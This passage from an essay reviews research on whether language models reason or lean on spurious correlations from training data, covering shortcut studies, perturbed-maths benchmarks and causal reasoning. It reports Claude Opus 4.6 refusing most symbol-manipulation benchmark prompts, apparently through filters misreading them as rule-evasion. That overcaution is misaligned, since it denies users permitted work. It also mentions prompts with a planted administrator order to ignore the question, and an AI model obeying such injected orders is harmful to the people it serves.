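Training models from scratch removes much of this uncertainty. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters on different collections of web text while keeping the training recipe the same. They then measured how poorly each collection matched a benchmark, using word frequencies alone. If Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark and P(w) is its share of the training text, the mismatch is

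−Σ Q(w) log P(w).

It is low when the words common in the benchmark are also common in the training text. On all ten benchmarks, a closer match went with higher accuracy.

Collections differ in more than word frequencies, so Kim and colleagues also selected documents from a single collection. They kept the ones that best matched seven commonsense benchmarks and trained models on equal amounts of text. Accuracy on those seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in mismatch, but it did not rise consistently on four others.

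Pre-training text clearly affected accuracy here, but the correlation was not necessarily spurious. Documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary often share its subject, and a model trained on more text about a subject should answer questions about it more accurately. The models also wrote no reasoning; each answer was the listed option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example of a shortcut from pre-training. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Larger countries tend to get more mentions in text, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and frequency, so choosing the country with more mentions is a useful guess. But that guess is wrong for this pair, because France gets more mentions than Brazil.

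Chan and colleagues trained models of 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with sentences that stated correct comparisons. At many points in training, they checked which of three features best predicted the models' choices: how often each country had appeared so far, the order of the two names in the question, or the true areas. Frequency always came first. What followed depended on the share of comparison sentences in the training data:

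| Comparison sentences | What followed the reliance on frequency |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | A lasting preference for one position in the question |
| 0.1% | A preference for position, then the correct comparison from about 2,500 steps |
| 1% | The correct comparison, within the first 1,000 steps |

In natural text, a few countries get most of the mentions, so they then sampled training text in which every country appeared about equally often. The early reliance on frequency became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they evened out the comparison sentences too. The models also learned the correct comparison sooner. This intervention on the training data shows that uneven frequencies in pre-training caused much of the reliance on frequency. With the natural frequencies, that reliance weakened during training but never went away completely.

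The same phases appeared in the same order in saved versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some tasks and model sizes skipped a phase. Recalling two facts and comparing them is simpler than a six-step deduction, so the experiment doesn't show how much such shortcuts matter in longer reasoning.

Results from small models may also overstate the effect of frequency. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, into pre-training text at controlled frequencies. Larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not.

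### Planting a correlation in fine-tuning

Researchers can also train a new association into a model. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples that paired names such as Paris and France. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the models on the same kinds of pairs, using either the usual pattern or one from another type of fact.

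Changing the pattern lowered accuracy from 93% to 42% in the 1-billion-parameter model, from 92% to 51% in the 7-billion one and from 94% to 40% in the 13-billion one, so increasing model size did not consistently reduce the drop. Replacing key words with their antonyms while keeping the pattern made almost no difference, and the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. Putting random words in the same pattern reduced this to 13%, so the pattern alone was not enough to produce the original answer reliably.

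These models clearly learned to use sentence patterns, but it is less certain that they were wrong to do so. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote vague sentences, saying only that one thing had a "fundamental association" with another, so the pattern was one of the few clues to which fact would complete the sentence. If someone says that Paris has an established relationship with something, "France" is a reasonable completion, but so are many others.

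They also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned, using prompts from a public collection of instructions. For a task of judging the sentiment of tweets, they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B, which had trained on this collection, got 85% right with patterns they classed as familiar and 48% with the others. GPT-4o got 69% and 36%.

Some of the drop in this comparison comes from the method. For each item, Shaib and colleagues classed a prompt as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A prompt that worked once will probably work again with a few synonyms swapped in, whatever the model learned in training. Shaib and colleagues also call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm that the model had trained on the collection.

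The fine-tuning experiment is still useful evidence that a model can acquire a shortcut after pre-training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how this could happen in preference training. If 90% of the preferred answers happened to contain a date such as 1947, a model might learn that answers with dates are better.

### Tracing answers to documents

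Another approach starts from a model's answer and looks for the training documents that contributed to it. Testing this directly, by removing each document and retraining the model, would take far too much compute, so influence functions estimate the result. Roughly, a document scores high if a small change to the model's weights that made the document more probable would also make the answer more probable. The calculation adjusts for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction the weights can change.

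Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They scored 5 million pre-training documents for their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical answers from each model. Each mathematical question involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation.

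For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in lower-ranked documents, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample.

The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to solve the problem. For every slope question, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included at least one that gave the method as code or a formula. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence slope questions with different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent for control questions that had similar wording but required no reasoning, though some of the overlap between the mathematical questions seemed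 to come from formatting.

This is good evidence that the models were not looking up memorised solutions. It is weaker evidence against spurious correlations, because a model can learn a procedure and a misleading cue from the same documents. The questions were also poorly suited to revealing such cues, since common sense does not favour any particular slope for a line. Ruis and colleagues say they do not deny that reasoning is brittle or relies on pre-training statistics.

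Ruis and colleagues sampled only 2.5 billion tokens of the pre-training text, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because the documents that ranked highly were so relevant. They also left out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers.

Influence scores can be misleading, since a document may score highly because of a feature that merely accompanies the relevant one. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores on small models in *Under the Influence*. They trained each model with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, to confirm that it had learned from them, and then checked whether the scores could find those sentences. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain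 the fact or construction.

Sindlinger and colleagues did not test reasoning, so their result does not contradict the earlier study. In their own check on fine-tuning data, Ruis and colleagues found that removing the most influential documents and retraining the model lowered its accuracy more than removing the same number at random. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) gives more direct support for learning from procedures. It reports that pre-training on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular algorithmic skills.

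### Later training as a rival source

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of OLMo-7B and T5-11B to separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning. They scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

Among models built on OLMo and T5, those that shared a pre-trained base had more similar biases than those that shared fine-tuning data. On a standard measure of how distinct groups are, with a maximum of 1, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither grouping separates the models sharply, but the same pattern appeared in models based on Llama 2 and Mistral. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so comparing them does not isolate the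 effect of pre-training text.

Belief bias is the closest of the 32 biases to the PrOntoQA effect, but its results are more complicated. Before fine-tuning, neither model showed any, with scores between −0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. After fine-tuning, the scores for invalid arguments rose to 0.53 in OLMo and 0.39 in T5. For valid arguments, T5's score rose to 0.50, but OLMo's fell to −0.32, the opposite of the human bias.

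When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most models kept the direction of bias on valid arguments associated with their pre-trained base, even though these figures alone suggest that fine-tuning is the source. Perhaps the association forms in pre-training but only shows after fine-tuning, because a model that cannot yet follow instructions doesn't make consistent judgements that a belief could distort. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so it cannot establish where biases in reasoning models come from.

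### What the human parallel explains

Lampinen and colleagues gave people and models the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test an if-then rule. The models were generally more accurate than the people, but the content of the rule affected the models more.

Models might show content effects, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is plausible, because they imitate human writing, which contains many bad arguments. Or they might learn to do this independently, because believing plausible conclusions usually works. Either could happen in pre-training. But people also show content effects, without having been trained to predict the next token of internet text, so these errors alone cannot show that such training caused them.

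*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* offers the more specific conjecture that in most texts containing logical arguments, the valid ones also have true premises. A model would then see few valid arguments with false premises and could learn to treat truth as a sign of validity. The paper does not test this. As in the experiment on country names, researchers could add valid arguments with false premises to the pre-training text and see whether the content effect shrinks.

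## What counts as a distribution shift, and how far accuracy falls

According to the argument, accuracy should fall when test problems break a learned association. How far it falls depends on what changed between training and testing. "Distribution shift" covers several kinds of change, and some make a problem harder whether or not they break an association.

### Kinds of shift

A shift in inputs makes some questions more common and others rarer, but the right answer to each stays the same. For example, a chatbot that learned mostly from programmers' questions might later serve schoolchildren. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures such shifts in a million real queries to OpenAI models. It uses MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike and close to 0 when they differ greatly. Prompts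 from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places scored 0.05.

They then fine-tuned models on prompts from one period, place or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on prompts like those in the test. The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average. A slightly worse answer counts as a loss just as a useless one does, so this figure does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%.

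When the relation between input and answer shifts, the same question has a different answer. For example, the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election. The answer to a self-contained deduction cannot change in this way, but the relation between one feature of the prompt and the answer can. If a test contains more absurd puzzles like the one about Fae, believable statements are less often the true ones. A shortcut that relies on such a feature can therefore fail when only the inputs shift.

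Other kinds of shift concern what the problem demands. For example, if a model has learned only to add and to double four-digit numbers, asking it to subtract is a shift in task, and asking it to add ten-digit numbers is a shift in length. Writing the numbers as words is a shift in format. Asking the model to add two numbers and then double the result is a shift in composition, because it has learned each operation but not the combination.

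Several of these changes also make a problem harder. A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve 96% of four-step problems but only 67% of forty-step ones, even if it uses the same method for both. A fall in accuracy on longer problems is therefore not enough to show that the solver lacked a general method.

### Deciding whether a problem is out of distribution

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, define the size of a shift as the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of problems. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. They use it to set an upper limit on a model's expected error in testing:

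test error ≤ training error + 2B × distance + a term that shrinks with more training examples,

where B is the largest error possible on one problem. Once the distance reaches 0.5, the middle term is as large as the largest possible error, so the limit permits any result at all.

The distance is also a poor predictor of which problems a model will get wrong. School arithmetic makes up a tiny fraction of the web, so a test of only school arithmetic is at a distance of almost 1 from web text. Yet models do very well on such tests. By this measure, nearly every specific use of a language model is far out of distribution, including uses where the model performs well.

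The training text of most commercial models is undisclosed, so nobody outside the company can calculate how far a problem is from it. People may instead infer the distance from the result, by assuming that a problem was out of distribution if the model failed and that the training text contained something similar if it succeeded. The claim that models fail out of distribution then becomes circular, since no result could count against it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that undisclosed data limits how precisely anyone can test their account on such models.

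To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to decide which problems are out of distribution before seeing the results. They can control the training data themselves, use problems that nobody has ever solved, or write new problems after a model's training has ended, though a new problem may still follow an old template.

### A "brittle mirage" in small models

Zhao and colleagues controlled the training data and trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch. Their problems used two operations on strings of two to six letters. One operation shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. In the main experiment, models had to apply two operations in turn, writing the intermediate string before the answer. The table shows how often the intermediate string and the answer were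 both exactly right.

| Test problems | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Same combinations of operations as in training | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A familiar operation with an unfamiliar one | 0% |
| Unfamiliar operations only | 0% |

They concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution.

The new combination is the most informative test. The models trained on three of the four ways to pair the operations and were tested on the fourth. They always wrote the intermediate string correctly but almost always got the answer wrong, so they evidently performed the first operation correctly and then applied the wrong second one. In another experiment, models learned the two operations in one order and then had to apply them in the reverse order. Every intermediate string was wrong, but every answer was right because the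 order doesn't affect the result. In both cases the models seem to have reproduced a familiar sequence of operations instead of the one requested.

The tests with unfamiliar operations tell us less. Unless the prompt explains an operation, nobody could apply it without having seen it before.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to get back to four. To test shifts in format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the prompt. Edits to the letters or the operations did the most harm, but some of these edits remove information the answer depends on, so they change more than the format.

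These models were small, but size alone doesn't explain the failures, at least up to 14 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues found similar behaviour at every size they tried, and also in LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on the same kind of data.

A better objection is that the training lacked variety. A model that sees only three pairs of operations can fit them perfectly by treating each pair as a separate task, without learning the individual operations. Pre-training text contains a huge number of procedures in many combinations, so learning the individual procedures helps prediction much more. The two larger models were pre-trained on such text, but the narrow fine-tuning could have taught them to treat each pair as a unit too.

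Zhao and colleagues also repaired these failures by fine-tuning the models on data that included the unseen operations or combinations. The models generally learned them quickly, even when they made up only 0.015% of the data. The researchers see this as more evidence that models depend on having seen similar patterns in training. But a model that needs so few examples had probably already learned most of the necessary skills.

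### School arithmetic with new numbers and irrelevant clauses

When the training text is unknown, researchers usually alter problems that a model may have seen. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems, into templates, then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each question. They tested 25 models, which wrote a chain of thought after seeing eight solved examples. For 21 models, accuracy on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. The drop for GPT-4o was negligible.

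GSM-Symbolic also tests longer questions. One asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call whose per-minute price drops after 10 minutes, and harder versions add another price cut and then a discount on large bills. Accuracy fell by more with each added clause, which the paper interprets as a sign of pattern matching. But the paper acknowledges that a clause does not add exactly one step. The discount, for example, requires the model to work out the bill, compare it with a threshold and then reduce it.

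Mirzadeh and colleagues' NoOp test adds to a maths problem a clause that sounds relevant but has no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing models solved versions of the same question did not reliably help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data.

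The results for new names and numbers are weaker evidence than they first seemed. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. The difference in accuracy between the original and new versions was statistically significant for only 8 models, even before correcting for the number of models tested. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. After adjusting for this, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight.

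The remaining failures seemed to have several causes. For Phi-2, the difference disappeared when the model wrote code to do the calculations, which suggests trouble with arithmetic. Gemma-2B did better when prompted to list the quantities first. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than learned patterns.

A test with only 100 questions could miss a small effect, so a non-significant result does not rule one out. Most models did worse on the new versions, but their results are not independent evidence of an effect, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. Anything unusual about those questions, such as their smaller numbers, would affect every model's results. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine NoOp, where the drops were much larger.

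Later models lose much less when names and numbers change. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions from GSM-Symbolic. It got 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions right. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in 5 only the altered version. Having the model write code instead of reasoning in words did not reduce the drop.

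Irrelevant information also seems to matter less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 questions in seven ways, including adding irrelevant but plausible sentences. With those sentences added, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 0.97 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.95 on a measure of accuracy that gives more weight to larger alterations. Both scores were about the same as on the unaltered questions, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.89 to 0.68. School arithmetic may now be too easy to expose the weakness in stronger models, and researchers have also made a NoOp version of the harder MATH500 problems.

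### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems and stranger alterations. It altered questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, in 13 ways that a program can exactly reverse. Some alterations affect words, such as inserting "not not" or stating that "most" means "least". Others reverse the letters in every word, interleave two problems or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. Each prompt explained how to recover the original text, except for the double negatives.

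Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the five open-weight models, average losses reached 54%, and some models got nothing right on certain alterations. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its score is a poor measure of how well it can reason. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook these prompts for attempts to get around its rules.

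Golikov and colleagues argue that the open models have overfitted to the usual appearance of mathematical text. That may be part of the explanation, but these models also had to decode the altered text before solving the problem, and a decoding error could ruin an otherwise correct solution. All the models coped fairly well with changes to words, which are the alterations closest to a change in surface content. The open models did worst when the alterations broke words into separate characters or spread them over a grid.

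On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was the same in both cases, so the 34-point difference must have come from decoding the text.

A limit on response length may also have contributed. Golikov and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens per response and counted unfinished responses as wrong. On one of the grid tasks, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing. Many of its attempts probably hit the limit, although a higher limit might only have made them longer.

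To study reasoning without decoding, Golikov and colleagues put several unaltered problems in one prompt, raised the token limit to 128,000 and scored only the last problem. All the open models did worse on that problem when they had to solve others first, while the proprietary models were more resistant. The wording of the scored problem had not changed, so a broken association between its surface content and the answer can't explain the loss. The researchers attribute it to interference from the model's own earlier reasoning.

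### Typing errors and changed numbers

Misspelled prompts are a more ordinary kind of shift. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelled 10% of the words in each prompt by replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent characters. Across four benchmarks, the keyboard-neighbour errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.3 percentage points with reasoning off and 14.7 with it on.

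They concluded that reasoning makes the damage worse, but they tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 items per benchmark. If we treat the samples as independent, the difference between the two losses is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The losses themselves are harder to attribute to chance. On GSM8K, swapped characters lowered the reasoning version's accuracy from 96% to 73%.

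Adding filler words such as "um" or "you know" to a prompt made almost no difference to the accuracy of the smaller open models. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, scored 84.5% on clean GSM8K problems, 84.0% with filler words and 56.9% with swapped characters. An unusual style alone was therefore not enough to cause the failures.

On GSM8K, whether an error affected a number mattered most. Among problems the open models had originally solved, a swap made the answer wrong 77% of the time if it affected a numeral and 33% of the time otherwise. But a swap that turns 48 into 84 changes the problem itself, not just its wording, so a model that correctly solves the problem as typed is marked wrong. A changed numeral also often leaves no sign of an error. Zhu and colleagues, who also traced how typing errors disturb the models' internal processing, found that no correction method working from the misspelled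 text helped consistently.

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the numbers in arithmetic problems and recalculated the answers. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. In the new version, she sells them to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May. Reported accuracy on GSM8K fell by 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B, 19 for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 26 for Gemma 4. On two sets of simpler problems, no model's accuracy fell by more than 3.4 points.

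The GSM8K figures overstate the drop in accuracy. Barker and colleagues altered only problems from the pool that GPT-OSS had solved, then measured every model's drop from 100%, although DeepSeek-R1 had solved only 83% of the original problems and Gemma 4 only 81%. Even if GPT-OSS had solved every problem that DeepSeek-R1 did, DeepSeek-R1 would have solved only 88% of the pool. It solved 81% of the altered problems, so if those were typical of the pool, its real drop was at most about 7 points.

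The GPT-OSS figure has a milder form of the same fault. Some of the model's original answers may have been lucky, so it would probably score below 100% on a second attempt at exactly the same problems.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of eight newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on clean and altered versions of multi-turn scientific tasks. In one set of results, average accuracy fell from 88.7% on the clean versions to 83.2% on the altered ones.

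### When "collapse" is the right word

Golsefid defines collapse as accuracy below 80% of the model's score on unaltered questions. For o4-mini, which scored 98%, the threshold is about 78%. Neither o4-mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash collapsed when Golsefid paraphrased the questions, introduced errors, changed the layout or added unnecessary material, even in the most severe versions. Both collapsed when the prompt contained strongly conflicting instructions, and on some kinds of unanswerable question.

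Conflicting instructions do not clearly test a model's reasoning about the problem. If the prompt ends with an apparent order from an administrator to ignore the question, a model that could have solved the problem might obey the order instead.

When an unanswerable question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini scored only 7% or 8% for recognising this, and they usually calculated an answer anyway. Nearly every problem in an arithmetic textbook has an answer, so the models may have learned to assume that there always is one, which would be a spurious correlation. Oddly, Phi4-mini, the weakest of the four models at ordinary questions, scored 47%.

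"Collapse" is a strong word for a score just under Golsefid's threshold, because a model that still solves more than three quarters of the problems clearly has some working method. The word suits cases where accuracy falls to about the level of guessing, as it did for Zhao and colleagues' models on new combinations, though even then it describes only the size of the loss and not its cause.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses data from a contest that labels a model's success on a problem "spurious" if any of seven kinds of alteration lowers accuracy by at least 25 points. One alteration adds a contradictory premise, so the correct response is that no solution exists. A model that solved the original problem by sound reasoning could therefore still get the label by missing the contradiction. Random variation is also more likely to produce the label because it depends on the largest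 of seven drops.

Finding the cause of a loss requires additional checks:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Broken association | The wrong answers are the ones the association predicts |
| Added difficulty | Accuracy also falls on equally demanding problems in a familiar form |
| Decoding effort | The model makes errors when it only has to recover the original text |
| Token limit | Accuracy improves when the limit is higher |
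| Refusal | Accuracy is normal on the problems the model attempts |

o1-mini's mistake on the kiwi problem is good evidence of a broken association. In most school problems every number matters, and a model that relied on this would try to use the five small kiwis in its calculation. Subtracting them gives 185, which was o1-mini's answer. The average drops in accuracy on scrambled AIME problems are much harder to interpret, since a model that misreads a grid could make almost any mistake.

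### Proofs of open problems

Unsolved mathematical problems are a demanding test of the strong reading of the argument, because no training text contains their solutions. AI systems solved several such problems in autumn 2026.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

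Four days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of operations needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4. Many researchers had expected the power to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's article of November 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A system that followed the prevailing opinion in its training text would have given the wrong answer.

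A defender of the strong reading could reply that these proofs only combine familiar kinds of step, which may well be true, but most proofs by people do the same. Combining familiar operations in a new way is also what Zhao and colleagues' small models failed to do. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as in-distribution, it is hard to think of a correct answer that would not, and the claim becomes circular again.

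The proofs do not show that pre-training alone is enough, because these systems also had further training, could search through many possible approaches and had tools for checking their work. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

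A checker can make up for much of a model's unreliability. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without a checker, only about one attempt in 38,000 will be correct throughout. If a checker rejects every wrong step immediately and the model tries again, the model will need only about 111 tries at individual steps on average. Real proofs are harder because a valid step can still lead nowhere, so the model also has to propose useful steps often enough for the search to succeed.

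A system could therefore prove a famous theorem and still make frequent mistakes on problems where nothing checks its work. Spurious correlations might even have caused many of the errors it discarded while working on the proof, and the finished proof would not show them.

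## Three meanings of causal reasoning

The argument concludes that language models reason statistically rather than causally. "Causally" could refer to the subject of the reasoning, the role of the written steps or the process inside the network, so the conclusion might deny any of three claims:

- The model answers questions about causes and effects correctly.
- The steps it writes cause its answer.
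- Its internal computation follows the logical structure of the problem.

A model can reason causally in any one of these senses and not in the other two. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a random forest, a simple statistical model that combines many decision trees, to answer questions about causes. Its inputs were features such as the question's length and whether it contained words like "increase". The random forest got 86.8% of the answers right, although it writes no steps and has no representation of what causes what.

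Suppose a language model is asked whether lighters cause lung cancer. It writes "people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often, so lighters cause lung cancer", and this written step causes it to answer "yes". The answer is wrong, and the computation did not account for smoking as a common cause.

The network whose weights Zhang and colleagues set by hand is an example of the remaining case. Its computation follows the logical structure of the puzzles, but it doesn't write out any steps and can't answer questions about causes.

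Researchers edit a model's reasoning steps to test whether those steps cause its answers, and they alter activity inside the network to study its internal computation. Most work on "causal reasoning in language models" is about whether models answer causal questions correctly, and whether training on text could ever be enough for them to do so.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the example of association is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. An intervention question might ask what would happen to floss sales if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste. A counterfactual question asks how a past case would have turned out if something had been different.

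An example in *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) is simple enough to work out at all three levels. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, presumably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, three fair coin flips determine a country's wealth, chocolate consumption and number of laureates. The first flip makes the country rich or poor. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if the second flip is heads, and has many laureates if the third is heads. A poor country eats little chocolate and has few laureates.

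| Level | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A country eats a lot of chocolate. Does it have many laureates? | 1/2 |
| Intervention | We make a country eat a lot of chocolate. Will it have many laureates? | 1/4 |
| Counterfactual | A country eats a lot of chocolate and has many laureates. Would it have had many if it had eaten little? | 1 |

Every country that eats a lot of chocolate without being forced to is rich, so whether it has many laureates depends only on the third coin. A country that we force to eat a lot of chocolate may be poor, so its chance of having many laureates is the same as any country's. Since chocolate has no effect on laureates, a country that has many would have had them however much chocolate it ate.

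The 1/4 can't be worked out from data on chocolate and laureates alone, because the same data could arise if chocolate really did produce laureates. Suppose a quarter of countries eat a lot of chocolate, and this raises their chance of having many laureates from 1/6 to 1/2. Every combination of chocolate and laureates is exactly as common as before, but making a country eat a lot of chocolate now gives it a 1/2 chance of many laureates instead of 1/4.

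Experiments can leave counterfactuals undetermined in the same way. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. A trial can't distinguish these possibilities if each patient either takes the drug or doesn't. But a patient who took it and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and not in the second.

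### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved in the causal hierarchy theorem that these gaps between levels are the normal case. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the theorem using the idea of "collapse". For an SCM M\* and two levels, i and a higher level j, level j collapses to level i if every SCM that gives the same level-i probabilities as M\* also gives the same level-j probabilities. Complete data at level i would then answer every question at level j. By the theorem, the set of SCMs for which this happens has measure zero. (This is the Lebesgue measure on a suitable encoding of SCMs, with those that agree on all counterfactuals treated as one.) Roughly, if an SCM is picked at random from a continuous range of possibilities, the probability that its level j collapses to level i is zero.

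*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives a stronger result for the step from association to intervention. Without further assumptions, observations never determine the effects of all interventions, whatever the SCM. By contrast, the effects of interventions do determine all counterfactuals in some SCMs.

Both results limit what a reasoner can determine from data alone, without causal assumptions such as knowledge of the graph. If a question describes the graph and gives enough probabilities, the answer follows by deduction, and the theorem does not prevent a model from deducing it.

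### Whether text can teach causes

Pearl has argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, applies this to language models and concludes that they have a "causal ceiling". Bai identifies next-token prediction with Granger causality, a notion from economics in which one series "causes" another if its past helps to predict the other's future. A falling barometer Granger-causes storms, although pushing its needle down would not cause one. On this view, a model trained only on passive data could not reason about interventions or counterfactuals, and reinforcement learning and search could at most improve its imitation of how people write about them.

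Pre-training teaches a model only which tokens tend to follow which, but those tokens can describe experiments. "Patients who were randomly given the drug recovered sooner" reports the result of an intervention, even to a reader who did not intervene. A model that learns only associations between tokens can therefore learn more about drugs and recoveries than how they are associated.

Zečević and colleagues have a stronger case because they accept this point, which they call a "loop hole" in the theorem. A language model can read on Wikipedia that altitude affects temperature, without the measurements a scientist could use to work it out. They define a "meta SCM" as an SCM whose ordinary observations contain answers to interventional questions about another SCM. A text that states which variables cause which is one such observation. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly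 only when the fact was in its training text and repeating it minimised the training error. Such a "causal parrot" would be reliable where the text is reliable but couldn't work out anything new.

Their own definition counts a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, wherever it got that answer. By that standard, even a model that only repeats its training text can be causal about altitude. The real disagreement is over new cases, where some of their results count against the conjecture. They asked 15 questions of the form "X causes Y and Y causes Z, so does X cause Z?", some of them about invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got all 15 right. No training text could have stated what a Quab causes. The model may well have learned from text that causes of causes are causes, but applying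 a general rule to unfamiliar things is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

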